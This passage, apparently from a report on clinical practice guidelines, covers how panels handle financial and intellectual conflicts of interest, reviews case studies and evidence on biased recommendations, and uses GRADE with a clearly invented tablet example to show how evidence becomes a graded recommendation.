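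The Network's rules on voting are now stricter than the Institute's. The Institute lets a minority of members with conflicts take part in decisions, while the Network's eighth principle excludes anyone with a direct financial conflict. For example, a panel of 12 might include five members who take fees from a drug's maker. If all five favour the drug and the other seven oppose it four to three, the full panel would back the drug by eight votes to four. Under the Network's principle, only the seven would vote, and the panel would reject the drug. The Network is more lenient about the chair, because it accepts one with an unavoidable conflict as long as a co-chair without conflicts leads the panel.

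Producers' policies are weakest on publication. Of the 28 that cover it, only six require the guideline to report how the producer assessed and managed the interests. A reader may therefore learn that a member took consulting fees but not whether that member voted. RIGHT-COI&F, a newer companion to the RIGHT reporting checklist, covers conflicts and funding in guidelines and producers' policies. Xun and colleagues recommend it to producers writing a policy and to anyone checking compliance. The AGREE II appraisal instrument also includes a score for editorial independence.

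Guidance on funders is even less detailed. Xun and colleagues found 28 manuals that addressed funding. Half of them required a statement that the funder's views had not influenced the recommendations, but only eight required the producer to name its funding source, and five limited the funder's authority. None required the producer to report how it spent the money.

Four drug companies, Eli Lilly, Johnson & Johnson, Novartis and UCB, paid for the *Clinical practice guideline for psoriasis management in Latin America* (2026). The authors state that the funders had no role in the content, deliberations or decisions, and that a central review found no conflict serious enough to restrict anyone's participation. The Institute's standard permits company money on these terms, but the American Medical Association adopted an ethics policy in June 2011 against direct funding by anyone with a financial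 interest in the recommendations, according to American Medical News (2012).

### Rules for members with conflicts

The simplest rule is to keep people with conflicts off the panel. WHO had such a policy in 2008, according to the Institute of Medicine. That year, the US Preventive Services Task Force barred anyone whose income from medical expert testimony or similar work exceeded $10,000 a year. For smaller financial or intellectual conflicts, its chair and vice chair could require a member to disclose the interest to the rest of the panel or to sit out a recommendation. NICE's 2008 policy was looser and kept people with conflicts out of leadership positions.

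The Institute limits members with conflicts of interest to a minority of the panel rather than excluding them, because some panels cannot do their work without people such as clinical specialists who earn much of their income from the services under review. The American Society of Clinical Oncology applied a similar rule to *Secondary Prevention of Cervical Cancer* (2022), where most panel members disclosed no relationship that counted as a conflict under its policy.

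The American cardiology societies preferred a balance of members with and without industry relationships. Their 2008 policy let up to half the members have such relationships, but barred those members from voting on the relevant recommendations and required a chair with no conflict. The Institute's standard allows fewer members with conflicts but lets them vote. Which rule gives industry less influence depends on how much a member can sway colleagues before the vote and whether those who should abstain do so.

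Guideline producers can also treat financial and intellectual conflicts differently. For the *Saudi Critical Care Society clinical practice guidelines* (2023) on preventing blood clots in trauma patients, the society banned direct financial conflicts. Members who might have an intellectual conflict, defined as leading research directly relevant to a recommendation, could stay on the panel but not vote on that recommendation.

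The 2008 rules are examples and not a guide to current practice. Xun and colleagues list later manuals from the cardiology societies (2010), WHO and NICE (2014) and the Task Force (2021).

### The kidney anaemia guideline of 2006

Chronic kidney disease often causes anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin in the blood. The drug erythropoietin treats the anaemia by stimulating the bone marrow to make more red blood cells. Medicare spent $1.8 billion on the drug in 2007, so even a small change in the recommended haemoglobin level could be worth a lot of money to the manufacturers.

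In 2001 the National Kidney Foundation recommended a haemoglobin target of 11 to 12 grams per decilitre. Correcting very low haemoglobin had clear benefits, but the value of raising it much further was uncertain. In 2006 a 16-member work group widened the target to 11 to 13. The group wrote that the evidence was insufficient to recommend routinely keeping patients at 13 or above, and it warned of the medical risks of doing so. It justified the wider range as more practical for doctors and patients.

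Critics objected that the group had raised the upper limit without good evidence that haemoglobin levels of 12 to 13 were as safe as 11 to 12, or that they noticeably improved patients' lives. The group also knew that two large, relevant trials had finished but not yet been published, and it went ahead without them. Later in 2006 a Cochrane review, using the same literature available to the group, found that raising haemoglobin to 13.3 or more instead of 12 did not reduce deaths. Within a year the two trials and a meta-analysis of several studies linked levels between 12 and 16 to more deaths and other harms, with no cardiovascular benefit. That range extends well above the group's limit, so the results do not establish how dangerous 12 to 13 was.

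Amgen, a major American manufacturer of erythropoietin, was the "founding and principal sponsor" of the guideline programme, and its logo was on the front cover. Most members of the work group had financial or research ties to companies that made or marketed the drug. Defenders of the process pointed to its standardised evidence review, two stages of internal and public review, full disclosure of conflicts, and formal restrictions on members' contact with sponsors. The Foundation reissued the guideline in 2007 in light of the new evidence, with an upper bound of 13.

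In its account of the case, the Institute of Medicine does not claim that the ties caused the change, and a wider range may have been more practical. The group's defenders say it had disclosed everything, but disclosure did not save the guideline's reputation. The Institute's later standard would have allowed at most seven members with conflicts on a panel of 16. However, it would not have required the group to wait for the two trials, and waiting might have helped patients more than any change of membership.

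A guideline on severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also damaged trust. Its main funder, Eli Lilly, was marketing a sepsis drug, rhAPC, and many panel members had ties to the company. Lilly and the panel maintained that the recommendations rested on high-quality randomised trials. According to the Institute of Medicine, many experts thought the panel had undervalued other kinds of study, which supported standard treatments, and had not dealt with the drug's side effects. Guidelines are normally right to favour randomised trials, so outsiders could not easily tell whether this panel had been rigorous or biased.

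### The chest physicians' experiment

The American College of Chest Physicians gave a methodologist primary responsibility for each chapter in the ninth edition of its guidelines on preventing and treating blood clots, published in 2012. Clinical experts with conflicts could help prepare and interpret the evidence, but they were not supposed to decide or vote on the recommendations that their conflicts affected. The policy treated intellectual conflicts as seriously as financial ones.

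Kotaska (2018), in *Venous thromboembolism prophylaxis may cause more harm than benefit*, reports that weak recommendations in the ninth edition largely replaced the strong ones in the eighth. The ninth edition also downgraded evidence from high quality to moderate and from moderate to low. Six of the eighth edition's seven authors had declared financial relationships with several makers of anti-clotting drugs, compared with one of the ninth edition's five.

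However, the new panel also changed which outcome it counted. Earlier editions relied on studies that screened patients for clots without symptoms, most of which never cause trouble. Screening finds such clots in 15–40% of patients after major general surgery. In one large meta-analysis, only 0.89% of general surgery patients not given heparin, an anti-clotting drug, developed clots with symptoms. In the same analysis, heparin prevented such a clot in about one patient in 147 and caused a major haemorrhage in about one in 67. A panel that counted only clots with symptoms would probably have weakened its advice regardless of its members' financial interests. Comparing the editions therefore cannot isolate the effect of the conflict policy, though methodologists may have been more willing than the previous authors to question the old measure.

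The voting restrictions mostly failed. At the final conference in 2011, members voted anonymously on nine controversial recommendations out of 628, after repeated instructions not to vote where they had a conflict. *Low anonymous voting compliance with the novel policy* (Neumann, Akl and colleagues, 2013) used a survey and the members' public declarations to estimate how many of those with conflicts had abstained. All 14 abstained on one recommendation, but on seven others compliance ranged from one member in 19 to one in three. If every improper vote went to the winning side, the breaches could have changed two recommendations.

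Anonymous ballots protect junior members from pressure, but here they also made it easy for ineligible members to vote unnoticed. The producer could address this by sending ballots only to eligible members, since it already has everyone's declarations.

*Exploring the experiences with a new policy for managing conflict of interest* reports that both the methodologists and the clinical experts were uneasy about their roles under the policy before the work began. In interviews afterwards, the methodologists were still the more positive group. Six of ten clinical experts liked the policy more than before, while the other four remained sceptical, especially about its emphasis on intellectual conflicts. The interviewers concluded that the policy may have shaped the recommendations more through the methodologists' leadership than through the exclusion of people with conflicts, and the voting figures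 support this.

A conflict policy binds only the producer that adopts it. The College had restricted the role of the eighth edition's first author in the ninth edition, but the same person was also first author of a starter kit for Canadian hospitals that appeared three months after the ninth edition. The kit recommended treatment to prevent clots for nearly every hospital patient. Kotaska reports that it relied on the old screening figures, received part of its funding from Pfizer, and contained no declaration of conflicts. In a convenience sample of protocols from 12 Canadian hospitals, 11 still recommended clot-preventing drugs for most patients.

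### Do conflicts change recommendations?

The largest synthesis of evidence is Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard and colleagues, 2020). It includes 21 studies that compared how often documents by authors with and without conflicts recommended a drug or device. Among guidelines, those with financial conflicts made favourable recommendations 26% more often (relative risk 1.26), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so the result is also compatible with no difference.

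The estimate comes from only four studies of 86 guidelines, and its interval is wide. If panels without conflicts recommend a certain kind of drug half the time, the central estimate implies that panels with conflicts recommend it 63% of the time, but the interval runs from about 47% to about 85%. Conflicts may therefore have no effect, or even make a recommendation slightly less likely.

Nejstgaard and colleagues also combined guidelines with three other kinds of document: reports of drug advisory committees, opinion pieces, and narrative reviews, which summarise research without a systematic method. The relative risk was again 1.26, but the interval narrowed to between 1.09 and 1.44, which excludes 1, the value for no effect. The extra precision came from documents that are written differently from guidelines. An editorial may have a single author and no systematic review behind it, and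 opinion pieces had the highest estimate of the four types, at 2.62. If a panel's procedures restrain its members' biases, the combined figure overstates the problem for guidelines. But the estimates for committee reports and narrative reviews were both 1.20, close to the one for guidelines, so combining them is not unreasonable. The researchers added the combined analysis after planning the separate ones.

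A more basic weakness is that 15 of the 21 studies compared documents that may have differed in other ways, such as in the drugs they covered. Companies may also hire experts who already like their products, or have more money to spend on experts when a drug works well. In either case, financial ties and favourable recommendations would occur together even if the money changed nobody's mind. Cochrane nevertheless interprets the evidence as an association between financial conflicts and favourable recommendations, and advises readers to prefer guidelines by authors without such conflicts. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (2023) takes the more cautious view that the influence of these conflicts on guidelines remains uncertain.

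A 2006 study described by the Institute of Medicine is consistent with the Cochrane estimate. It found that members of the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration seldom stood aside because of a conflict of interest. In most of the meetings, the vote was less favourable to the drug when members with conflicts were excluded.

*Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Campsall, Colizza and colleagues, 2016) asked guideline producers which of 18 procedures for managing conflicts of interest they used. Each additional procedure was associated with 9% fewer recommendations in favour of patented products in a producer's guidelines and 32% more against them. The negative recommendations were rare, at about one for every five guidelines. Producers that adopt many procedures may already be more sceptical of new drugs, so this is weak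 evidence that the procedures made the difference.

Financial ties probably tilt guidelines towards the products concerned, but nobody has measured well by how much. Guideline producers also have a reason to set strict rules however small the effect is, because people who suspect bias stop trusting a guideline even if its advice is sound, as the kidney and sepsis panels discovered.

### Undeclared payments and broken rules

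Most conflict rules depend on honest declarations. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (Lexchin, 2026) cites a review of 37 studies with 14,764 guideline authors, of whom 45% had at least one conflict. The share ranged from 6% to 100%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular field. In the ten studies with data on undisclosed conflicts, 32% of authors had received payments they had not declared.

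Conflicts of interest can go almost entirely undisclosed. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (2013) examined 45 guidelines from Denmark and identified conflicts for 135 of their 254 authors. Only one guideline included a disclosure statement, which covered three people.

More recent figures show that many conflicts still go undeclared. Lexchin reports that, of 270 American physicians who wrote 20 guidelines published in 2020, 101 declared no financial conflict although they had received money from industry. Another 72 made accurate declarations, but 68 of them had nothing to declare and only four had a financial conflict. The American payments database records transfers of anything over $10, so some of the undeclared payments may have been as small as the price of a lunch. Lexchin would not excuse these omissions, because other research has linked meals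 worth $20 or less to more prescribing of the sponsor's drug.

Some producers also break their own rules. Campsall and colleagues examined 290 guidelines that 95 producers had posted on the American clearinghouse in 2012. In a survey, 41 producers said they required most members to be free of conflicts, but 25 of them had issued at least one guideline in which most members disclosed financial relationships with biomedical companies.

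That figure may be an overestimate. The survey ran from December 2013 to April 2014, so some producers may have adopted the rule after publishing the guideline. Some of the relationships may also have been unrelated to the topic, so the producer could say they were not conflicts. Even so, 61% is a high rate for a rule that a producer can check by counting. Of the 60 producers that described their procedures, only 15 had a procedure for dealing with violations.

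The same research found that 60 of the 95 producers received money from biomedical companies, but only four of the 290 guidelines disclosed the producer's own financial relationships. A panel without conflicts may therefore work for a society that depends on industry for part of its budget, and readers of the guideline would have no way of knowing.

Even when a disclosure is accurate, a reader who learns that an author consults for a company cannot tell how much less to trust the author's advice. Lexchin argues that disclosure can also make matters worse. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect their advice to be given less weight. They may also feel freer to behave badly once they have disclosed, as some experiments suggest people do after behaving well. Listeners may take a disclosure as a sign of honesty and trust the speaker more. The evidence for these effects comes from outside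 guideline panels, but it is consistent with the kidney guideline, where disclosure without limits on panel membership achieved little.

### Advice without a vote

The main objection to strict rules is that they exclude the people who know the most. The Institute of Medicine accepts that some experts may have no substitutes, and says that experts with conflicts can advise the panel as consultants and comment on drafts without being members. NICE's non-voting experts worked on the same principle.

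People without conflicts are also easier to find than the objection implies. The lead author of a study of cardiovascular guidelines from 2004 to 2008 told American Medical News that 44% of panel members had no financial conflicts, even though the specialty receives a great deal of industry money. This does not prove that the 44% knew as much as their colleagues, and a rare disease may have only a handful of experts, all of whom have worked with the one company that makes a treatment. But the number of experts without conflicts can grow, because some specialists will turn down consulting fees if they know in advance that accepting them means losing their vote on the guideline.

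Advisers who cannot vote can still sway the panel. A confident specialist who explains the evidence to a room of generalists may settle the matter before anyone votes. The chest physicians' approach offers some protection, since a methodologist without conflicts makes the final decision on how the panel summarises and rates the evidence. The Network's seventh principle also offers some protection by requiring a balance of opinion among the experts the panel consults.

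### Should opinions count as conflicts?

Most writers on the subject count intellectual conflicts as conflicts of interest. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (2025) found 198 articles that would treat non-financial interests as conflicts of interest, seven that would not and one that took no position. The count is lopsided partly because people who reject the idea have less reason to write about it. *Understanding “interests”* (2025) acknowledges that researchers have studied the effects of non-financial conflicts less than those of financial ones, but says there is growing evidence that non-financial conflicts cause problems.

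Cochrane found only one study that provides direct evidence from guidelines. It covered 12 guidelines, and panels that included radiologists were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast screening. The confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 4.77, so the result is again compatible with no effect. Radiologists are also paid for reading mammograms, so the study cannot separate the influence of their opinions from that of their income. The experiments with surgeons and primary care doctors have the same problem.

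Counting intellectual conflicts makes a practical difference. *Considering intellectual, in addition to financial, conflicts of interest proved important* analysed 4,030 disclosures by the 102 panellists for the ninth edition of the chest physicians' guidelines. For 63 of the 431 recommendations (15%), at least one panellist had an intellectual conflict serious enough to cost them their vote, but nobody had a financial conflict that serious. A policy that covered only financial conflicts would have imposed no restrictions on those recommendations.

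Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue against this expansion. They point to substantial evidence that financial conflicts systematically bias research, and think that grouping these conflicts with interests in general confuses how to manage either. As a warning, they cite a 2005 Scottish lawsuit by a smoker against Imperial Tobacco, in which the judge considered the company's well-paid expert witnesses less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones. They would manage other interests through fair representation and accountability.

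Deciding which interests count as conflicts is also difficult. In *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, a 2015 interview study at NICE, chairs and senior staff found shareholdings and paid advisory work fairly easy to identify, but research interests were common and difficult to judge. One staff member noted that most academics publish, and that anyone who publishes on a treatment has in some sense been outspoken about it. A definition that broad would disqualify nearly everyone with relevant knowledge. It would also give anyone who dislikes a panel's advice a pretext for removing its members. This concern became more concrete in 2025, when the US health secretary cited conflicts of interest in dismissing the federal vaccine committee.

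Bero and Grundy are right that a published opinion differs from a payment, because a member can refuse a payment and a panel needs people with informed opinions. But someone who led the main trial of a drug is poorly placed to judge the trial's quality, whether or not they were paid. The Saudi society's rule addresses this more precisely than a general ban on strong views, because it applies only to people who led directly relevant research, and they lose one vote but stay on the panel. A mixed panel is a better remedy than exclusion for broader loyalties, such as a surgeon's faith in surgery.

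## How evidence becomes a recommendation

A panel with suitable members and few conflicts of interest still has to turn a set of studies into advice. The Institute of Medicine's fourth, fifth and sixth standards govern this work, and an example with invented figures can show how they fit together. Suppose a panel has to advise adults with a chronic heart condition about a new daily tablet that keeps some patients out of hospital but causes serious bleeding in a few others.

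### Framing the question

Panels usually frame a clinical question by naming the population, intervention, comparison and outcomes (PICO). *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) gives detailed guidance on this structure. For the tablet, the population is adults with the heart condition, the intervention is the tablet plus usual care, and the comparison is usual care alone. The outcomes are hospital admission and serious bleeding within a year.

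A guideline should compare a treatment with something clinicians might really do instead. Many trials compare a drug with a placebo, but *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* points out that no clinician offers patients a placebo. It criticises NICE for recommending drugs that support the circulation of children in septic shock without comparing the drugs with each other, leaving doctors unsure which one to use.

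A panel should judge the tablet by outcomes that matter to patients, such as whether it keeps them out of hospital. Trials that measure how much blood the heart pumps can be shorter and smaller, but a drug can improve the heart's output without keeping anyone out of hospital, and few patients would accept a risk of bleeding for a better test result.

The Institute of Medicine advises panels to decide at the start which questions to ask, which outcomes to consider and which types of evidence to accept, and to write down how the answers would lead to a recommendation. Otherwise reviewers waste time on irrelevant studies, and readers can't tell which steps in the argument rest on research and which on opinion.

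Even a well-framed question can be too narrow. In a 2005 study that the Institute of Medicine describes, Boyd and colleagues applied the guidelines for five chronic conditions to an imaginary 79-year-old woman who had all five. She would have had to take 12 medicines in 19 doses a day, and some could have made her other conditions worse. Each guideline may have been sound for a patient with only one disease. Trials often exclude people with several diseases, so guideline panels have little evidence about them. The Institute of Medicine's committee set no standard for this problem.

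### The review team and the panel

Under requirement 4.2, when a team reviews the evidence specifically for one guideline, the team and the panel must discuss the scope, approach and output.

Guideline producers have organised the relationship between evidence reviewers and the panel in different ways. At its consensus conferences, the US National Institutes of Health kept the two groups completely apart so that clinical experts could not bias the review. The panel received answers to a fixed list of questions and could not ask for more. Other panels use an existing review, which saves money but may leave out the latest trials or some of the panel's questions. In small societies, the same people often review the evidence and write the advice, and they may not include a methodologist. The Institute of Medicine encourages these societies to work with other producers or use publicly funded reviews.

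The committee preferred to keep the reviewers and the guideline panel as separate teams in regular contact. Before the first meeting, the reviewers may train panel members to select studies and rate evidence, while the clinicians explain the finer points of the clinical questions. The two groups agree on the scope by the end of that meeting. At the second meeting, the reviewers present their findings, and both groups interpret them and discuss their quality. The panel can ask for more data, for example on harms in a particular group of patients, and the reviewers run the extra analyses before the final meeting, where everyone discusses the draft recommendations and their ratings. The US Preventive Services Task Force works roughly this way with the outside teams it commissions.

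Contact between the panel and the reviewers helps when a cardiologist on the tablet panel tells the reviewers at the start that the older trials used a dose nobody prescribes any more. The same comment is more worrying if it comes after those trials have shown disappointing results. In the committee's own account, clinicians suggest at the second meeting that some features of a study deserve more weight than others, which may reflect expertise or bias. A panel can guard against bias by fixing the rules for including studies before anyone sees results and by recording later changes. Guideline professionals surveyed by Wolfkiel and colleagues identified the link between guidelines and systematic reviews as one of the main areas of the standard to revise.

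Without a proper review, readers can't easily tell what the evidence contributed to a recommendation. The Institute of Medicine describes a comparison of 15 guidelines on type 2 diabetes from 13 countries. Only 18% of the studies cited in a guideline were also cited in any of the others, yet the guidelines largely agreed on treatment. Different studies may have supported the same treatments, or panels may have chosen references that supported what their members already did. A 2004 study by Raine and colleagues gives some support to the second explanation. Clinicians' judgements matched the research evidence 51% of the time, and the clinicians accepted evidence more readily when it agreed with their current practice.

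### Rating certainty with GRADE

The fifth standard requires panels to rate their certainty and the strength of their advice, but it does not prescribe a rating system. The first such system, from the Canadian task force in 1979, rated evidence only by study design, so a badly run randomised trial counted as good evidence. By 2004 there were dozens of systems. That year, twelve evaluators compared six leading systems and agreed poorly with each other. They thought none of the six was likely to make clear the difference between good evidence and strong advice. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) came out of that work, and more than 110 organisations now endorse it.

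GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Reviewers rate each outcome separately, because the same trials may measure admissions well but bleeding badly. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while evidence from observational studies starts at low because patients who choose a treatment may differ from those who don't. Guidance differs on where some non-randomised studies should start. The Australian government guidance, NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, also starts non-randomised trials at high. GRADEpro's *GRADEing outcomes step-by-step* starts non-randomised studies at low unless reviewers have applied ROBINS-I, a tool for judging bias.

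Reviewers then rate the evidence down for any of five reasons:

- Risk of bias: the researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the results, for example by losing track of many patients.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the patients, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from those in the panel's question.
- Imprecision: the studies are too small or the range of plausible effects is too wide.
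- Publication bias: researchers or companies have probably left disappointing results unpublished.

Indirectness is a common problem. A 2007 evaluation of nine national guidelines on cardiovascular risk found that high-quality evidence supported only 28% of 369 treatment recommendations. According to the Institute of Medicine, trials were most often rated down because they had enrolled highly selected patients.

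Reviewers can also rate evidence up, mainly when it comes from observational studies. *Guidelines on diagnosis and management of gastroesophageal reflux disease*, from Italian paediatric societies, lists the three accepted reasons: a large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and plausible biases that would have hidden the effect.

GRADE ratings still depend on judgement. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine reported that GRADE's creators had found very low agreement between people rating the same evidence, and that nobody had tested whether the ratings were valid. A GRADE rating is therefore a poor measurement, but it is useful because it records the reasons for a panel's judgement. If two panels disagree about the tablet, a reader can see that one of them rated the trials down for bias and can check the trials to decide which panel was right.

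### The invented tablet in figures

With usual care, 100 of every 1,000 patients go into hospital within a year. In the trials, the tablet had a relative risk of 0.80 for hospital admission, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.98. Multiplying 100 by 0.80 gives 80 admissions, so the tablet prevents 20. The ends of the interval give 65 and 98 admissions, so the tablet might plausibly prevent as many as 35 or as few as 2. Serious bleeding affects 10 in 1,000 patients on usual care. The tablet's relative risk for bleeding is 1.5, so 15 in 1,000 patients who take it have serious bleeding, 5 more than with usual care.

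Reviewers set out such results in a summary of findings table, with one row for each important outcome. Schünemann and Higgins, in Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, allow up to seven rows. The tablet needs only two:

| Outcome within a year (invented) | Usual care | With the tablet | Difference per 1,000 | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission | 100 per 1,000 | 80 per 1,000 | 20 fewer (35 fewer to 2 fewer) | Moderate |
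| Serious bleeding | 10 per 1,000 | 15 per 1,000 | 5 more (1 fewer to 14 more) | Moderate |

The rating for admissions depends on how much benefit patients would want before taking a tablet every day. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls this threshold the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients regard as important. Suppose patients put it at 10 fewer admissions per 1,000. The best estimate, 20 fewer, is above the threshold, so the reviewers rate how certain they are that the benefit is important. But the interval runs from 35 down to 2, so the benefit may be below the threshold, and the reviewers rate the evidence down one level for imprecision, from high to moderate. They do the same for bleeding, because the trials recorded few bleeds and the interval includes the possibility of no increase.

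If the panel had asked only whether the tablet prevents any admissions, the threshold would have been zero, and certainty would have stayed high because the interval does not reach zero. Guyatt and colleagues show the same effect with real trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, which found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 6 to 52 fewer. Reviewers would rate this evidence down if they set the threshold at 10 deaths, but not if they set it at 5. A panel should choose its threshold before seeing the results, because otherwise it could pick one that gives the rating it wants. Guyatt and colleagues want the threshold to reflect patients' values but accept that panels may have to estimate it, sometimes from clinical experience.

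Wider intervals can lower the certainty rating by two levels. In a review of lower steroid doses for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, the best estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. Because the lower dose might prevent many deaths or cause many, Guyatt and colleagues would rate the evidence as low even if the trials had no other faults. They suggest that reviewers who are unsure whether to take off one level or two try stating the result in plain language, using "likely" for moderate certainty and "may" for low. The tablet likely prevents an important number of admissions, whereas the lower steroid dose may reduce deaths.

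### Weighing benefits against harms

The panel also needs one certainty rating for the whole decision. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains that this is usually the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision. The evidence for both of the tablet's outcomes is rated moderate, so the overall rating is moderate. If the evidence on bleeding had been rated low, the overall rating would have been low too, however good the trials were on admissions.

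Panels then work through an evidence-to-decision table, in which each row is a question with a fixed set of answers. In a Japanese example from JSICM, which compares dopamine with adrenaline, the panel could call the desirable effects trivial, small, moderate or large, or answer that they vary or that it doesn't know. The tablet panel might fill in its table like this:

| Row | Judgement (invented) | Reason |
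|---|---|---|
| Problem | Yes, a priority | One patient in ten goes into hospital each year |
| Desirable effects | Moderate | 20 fewer admissions per 1,000 |
| Undesirable effects | Small | 5 more serious bleeds per 1,000 |
| Certainty of evidence | Moderate | Imprecise results for both outcomes |
| Values | Possibly important variability | Some patients fear a bleed much more than an admission |
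| Balance of effects | Probably favours the tablet | Depends on how bad a bleed is |
| Costs, equity, acceptability, feasibility | Little effect on the decision | The tablet is cheap and patients take it at home |

The balance of effects is the hardest row to judge. If patients think a bleed is as bad as an admission, the net benefit is equivalent to 15 admissions avoided per 1,000. If they think a bleed is twice as bad, the net benefit falls to 10, and if they think it is four times as bad, there is none. If the true benefit is at the bottom of its interval, the tablet prevents 2 admissions and causes 5 bleeds per 1,000, and hardly anyone should take it.

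GRADE bases the strength of a recommendation on how patients would choose. A recommendation is strong if all or almost all fully informed people would make the same choice, and conditional (many guidelines say "weak") if most would but a minority would not. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) generally reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty. The evidence for the tablet meets that standard, but some patients would sensibly refuse it, so the panel should make a conditional recommendation in favour.

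High-certainty evidence can still lead to a weak recommendation. Good trials show that anti-clotting drugs reduce the risk of another clot after a first deep vein thrombosis with no obvious cause. The Institute of Medicine nevertheless considers only a weak recommendation justified for all such patients, because they differ in their risk of bleeding and their willingness to accept treatment and monitoring.

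Panels can also interpret the same evidence correctly and still reach opposite conclusions because they value outcomes differently. Three American bodies considered whether to test the healthy siblings of someone with coeliac disease. One recommended testing, another advised against it, and the third left the decision to doctor and patient. The Institute of Medicine thinks they probably disagreed about whether a lower risk of lymphoma and better general health are worth the burden of a gluten-free diet and a lifelong diagnosis.

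When benefits and harms are closely balanced, a panel can decide on patients' behalf or leave the choice to each patient. Panels understand the evidence better than most patients do, but they may misjudge what patients want. Shared decisions respect individual preferences, but they take time that clinicians may not have, and some patients would much rather be given an answer. The Institute of Medicine accepts both approaches, but a panel that decides for patients must explain its value judgements, and a panel that leaves the choice open must tell clinicians what to discuss with patients.

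Choosing which rows to include is also a value judgement. GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Takes on the Planet* (2026) describes a new optional row for environmental effects. When the researchers applied it to a published guideline on red meat, it would have changed a conditional recommendation from continuing current consumption to reducing it, even though the nutritional evidence was the same. A clinician who wants to know only what is best for the patient might object, but can find and discount the environmental effect because it has its own row.

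### Wording the advice

The sixth standard calls for a standard form of words, precise enough in strong recommendations for someone to check compliance. GRADE's convention is to start a strong recommendation with "we recommend" or "clinicians should", and a conditional one with "we suggest" or "clinicians might". The tablet panel could write:

*For adults with this heart condition whose risk of hospital admission is about 10% a year, we suggest adding the tablet to usual care (conditional recommendation, moderate certainty). Discuss the risk of serious bleeding first. Patients who are particularly worried about bleeding may reasonably decline.*

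The text should state the risk of admission because the benefit depends on it. Only 25 in 1,000 patients with a milder form of the condition go into hospital each year, so at the same relative risk the tablet would prevent just 5 admissions per 1,000. If their risk of bleeding were the same, the tablet would cause as many bleeds as it prevented admissions.

To judge whether clinicians follow this advice, an auditor could check whether the notes record a discussion of bleeding. The auditor should not count prescriptions, since some patients ought to refuse the tablet. If larger trials later established a benefit of 20 to 30 fewer admissions and ruled out any extra bleeding, the panel could write that clinicians should offer the tablet within a month of diagnosis to every adult whose yearly risk is 10% or more. An auditor could check that from dates and records, but could not check "Consider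 the tablet where clinically appropriate", because a clinician who never prescribed it could always claim to have considered it.

Clear wording seems to make doctors more likely to follow a recommendation. In a 1998 study cited by the Institute of Medicine, Dutch general practitioners followed clear recommendations 67% of the time and vague ones 35% of the time. Clear recommendations may also concern simpler tasks, so wording might not explain the whole gap. But in an experiment using descriptions of patients with back pain, doctors given specific guidelines ordered more appropriate nerve and muscle tests, and fewer inappropriate ones, than doctors given vague guidelines.

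A recommendation can also be more precise than the evidence supports. Smear tests for cervical cancer are effective at any interval from one to three years. If a panel insisted on a test every two years, its recommendation would be easy to audit, but the panel would have invented the number. Lawyers and insurers might then treat a doctor who chose three years as negligent. A range of one to three years is a better recommendation, and an auditor can still check it.

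### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

A strong recommendation means clinicians can act without much discussion. If a panel is unsure how well a treatment works, it can rarely be sure that the benefits outweigh the harms for nearly everyone. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* therefore treats strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence as a "red flag".

GRADE accepts exceptions. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, from a platform for writing guidelines, counts five, which *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* condenses into four:

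- The patient's life is in danger and the treatment may save it.
- The benefit is uncertain but the harm is certain.
- Two options have equivalent benefits, and one is less harmful or costs less.
- The treatment might cause a catastrophe.

*Paradigmatic situations in which a strong recommendation may be warranted*, an appendix drawn from a 2013 GRADE paper by Andrews and colleagues, gives an example of the first exception. A patient on warfarin, an anti-clotting drug, is bleeding inside the skull. The evidence that plasma or vitamin K helps is poor, but the patient may die before the doctor decides what to do. The other exceptions mostly support advice against a treatment or in favour of the safer of two options, so panels have much less room to strongly recommend doing something on weak evidence than to recommend against it.

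MAGICapp explains the exceptions in terms of regret. A panel may give strong advice when it would have little to regret if later research proved the advice wrong. The tablet would fail this test if the evidence for it were of low certainty. If 100,000 patients took it on strong advice and it turned out to prevent no admissions, about 500 of them would have had a serious bleed without benefit, while being treated for a heart condition that was not immediately life-threatening.

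Danger to life does not by itself justify an exception. Sepsis kills quickly, and activated protein C, the drug at the centre of the sepsis guideline controversy, once had prominent support as a treatment for septic shock. Later research found that it increased bleeding and did not reduce deaths. A panel that relies on the life-threatening exception should still say how likely the treatment is to cause harm, and be ready to withdraw the advice.

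Readers often cannot check for this fault. A 2009 evaluation cited by the Institute of Medicine found that 52.6% of nearly 1,300 recommendations sampled from the American clearinghouse did not state their strength. Stated ratings may also be wrong, and a reader who checked only the labels would not notice a strong recommendation with an inflated certainty rating. A 2020 European guideline on bedside ultrasound for critically ill children rated the evidence for 28 of its 39 recommendations as moderate, but it cited only seven randomised trials, all on placing central lines, and presented no summary of the evidence.

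### Advice without a rating

Some advice hardly needs a systematic review. For example, the tablet panel might tell clinicians to warn patients about bleeding before prescribing. Nobody would run a trial that withheld the warning from half the patients, so searching for one would be pointless. GRADE calls this kind of advice a good practice statement, and panels issue it without formally rating the evidence. *Good or best practice statements* (2022) describes the usual case, in which a panel is highly confident that the benefits clearly outweigh the harms, but the supporting evidence is indirect.

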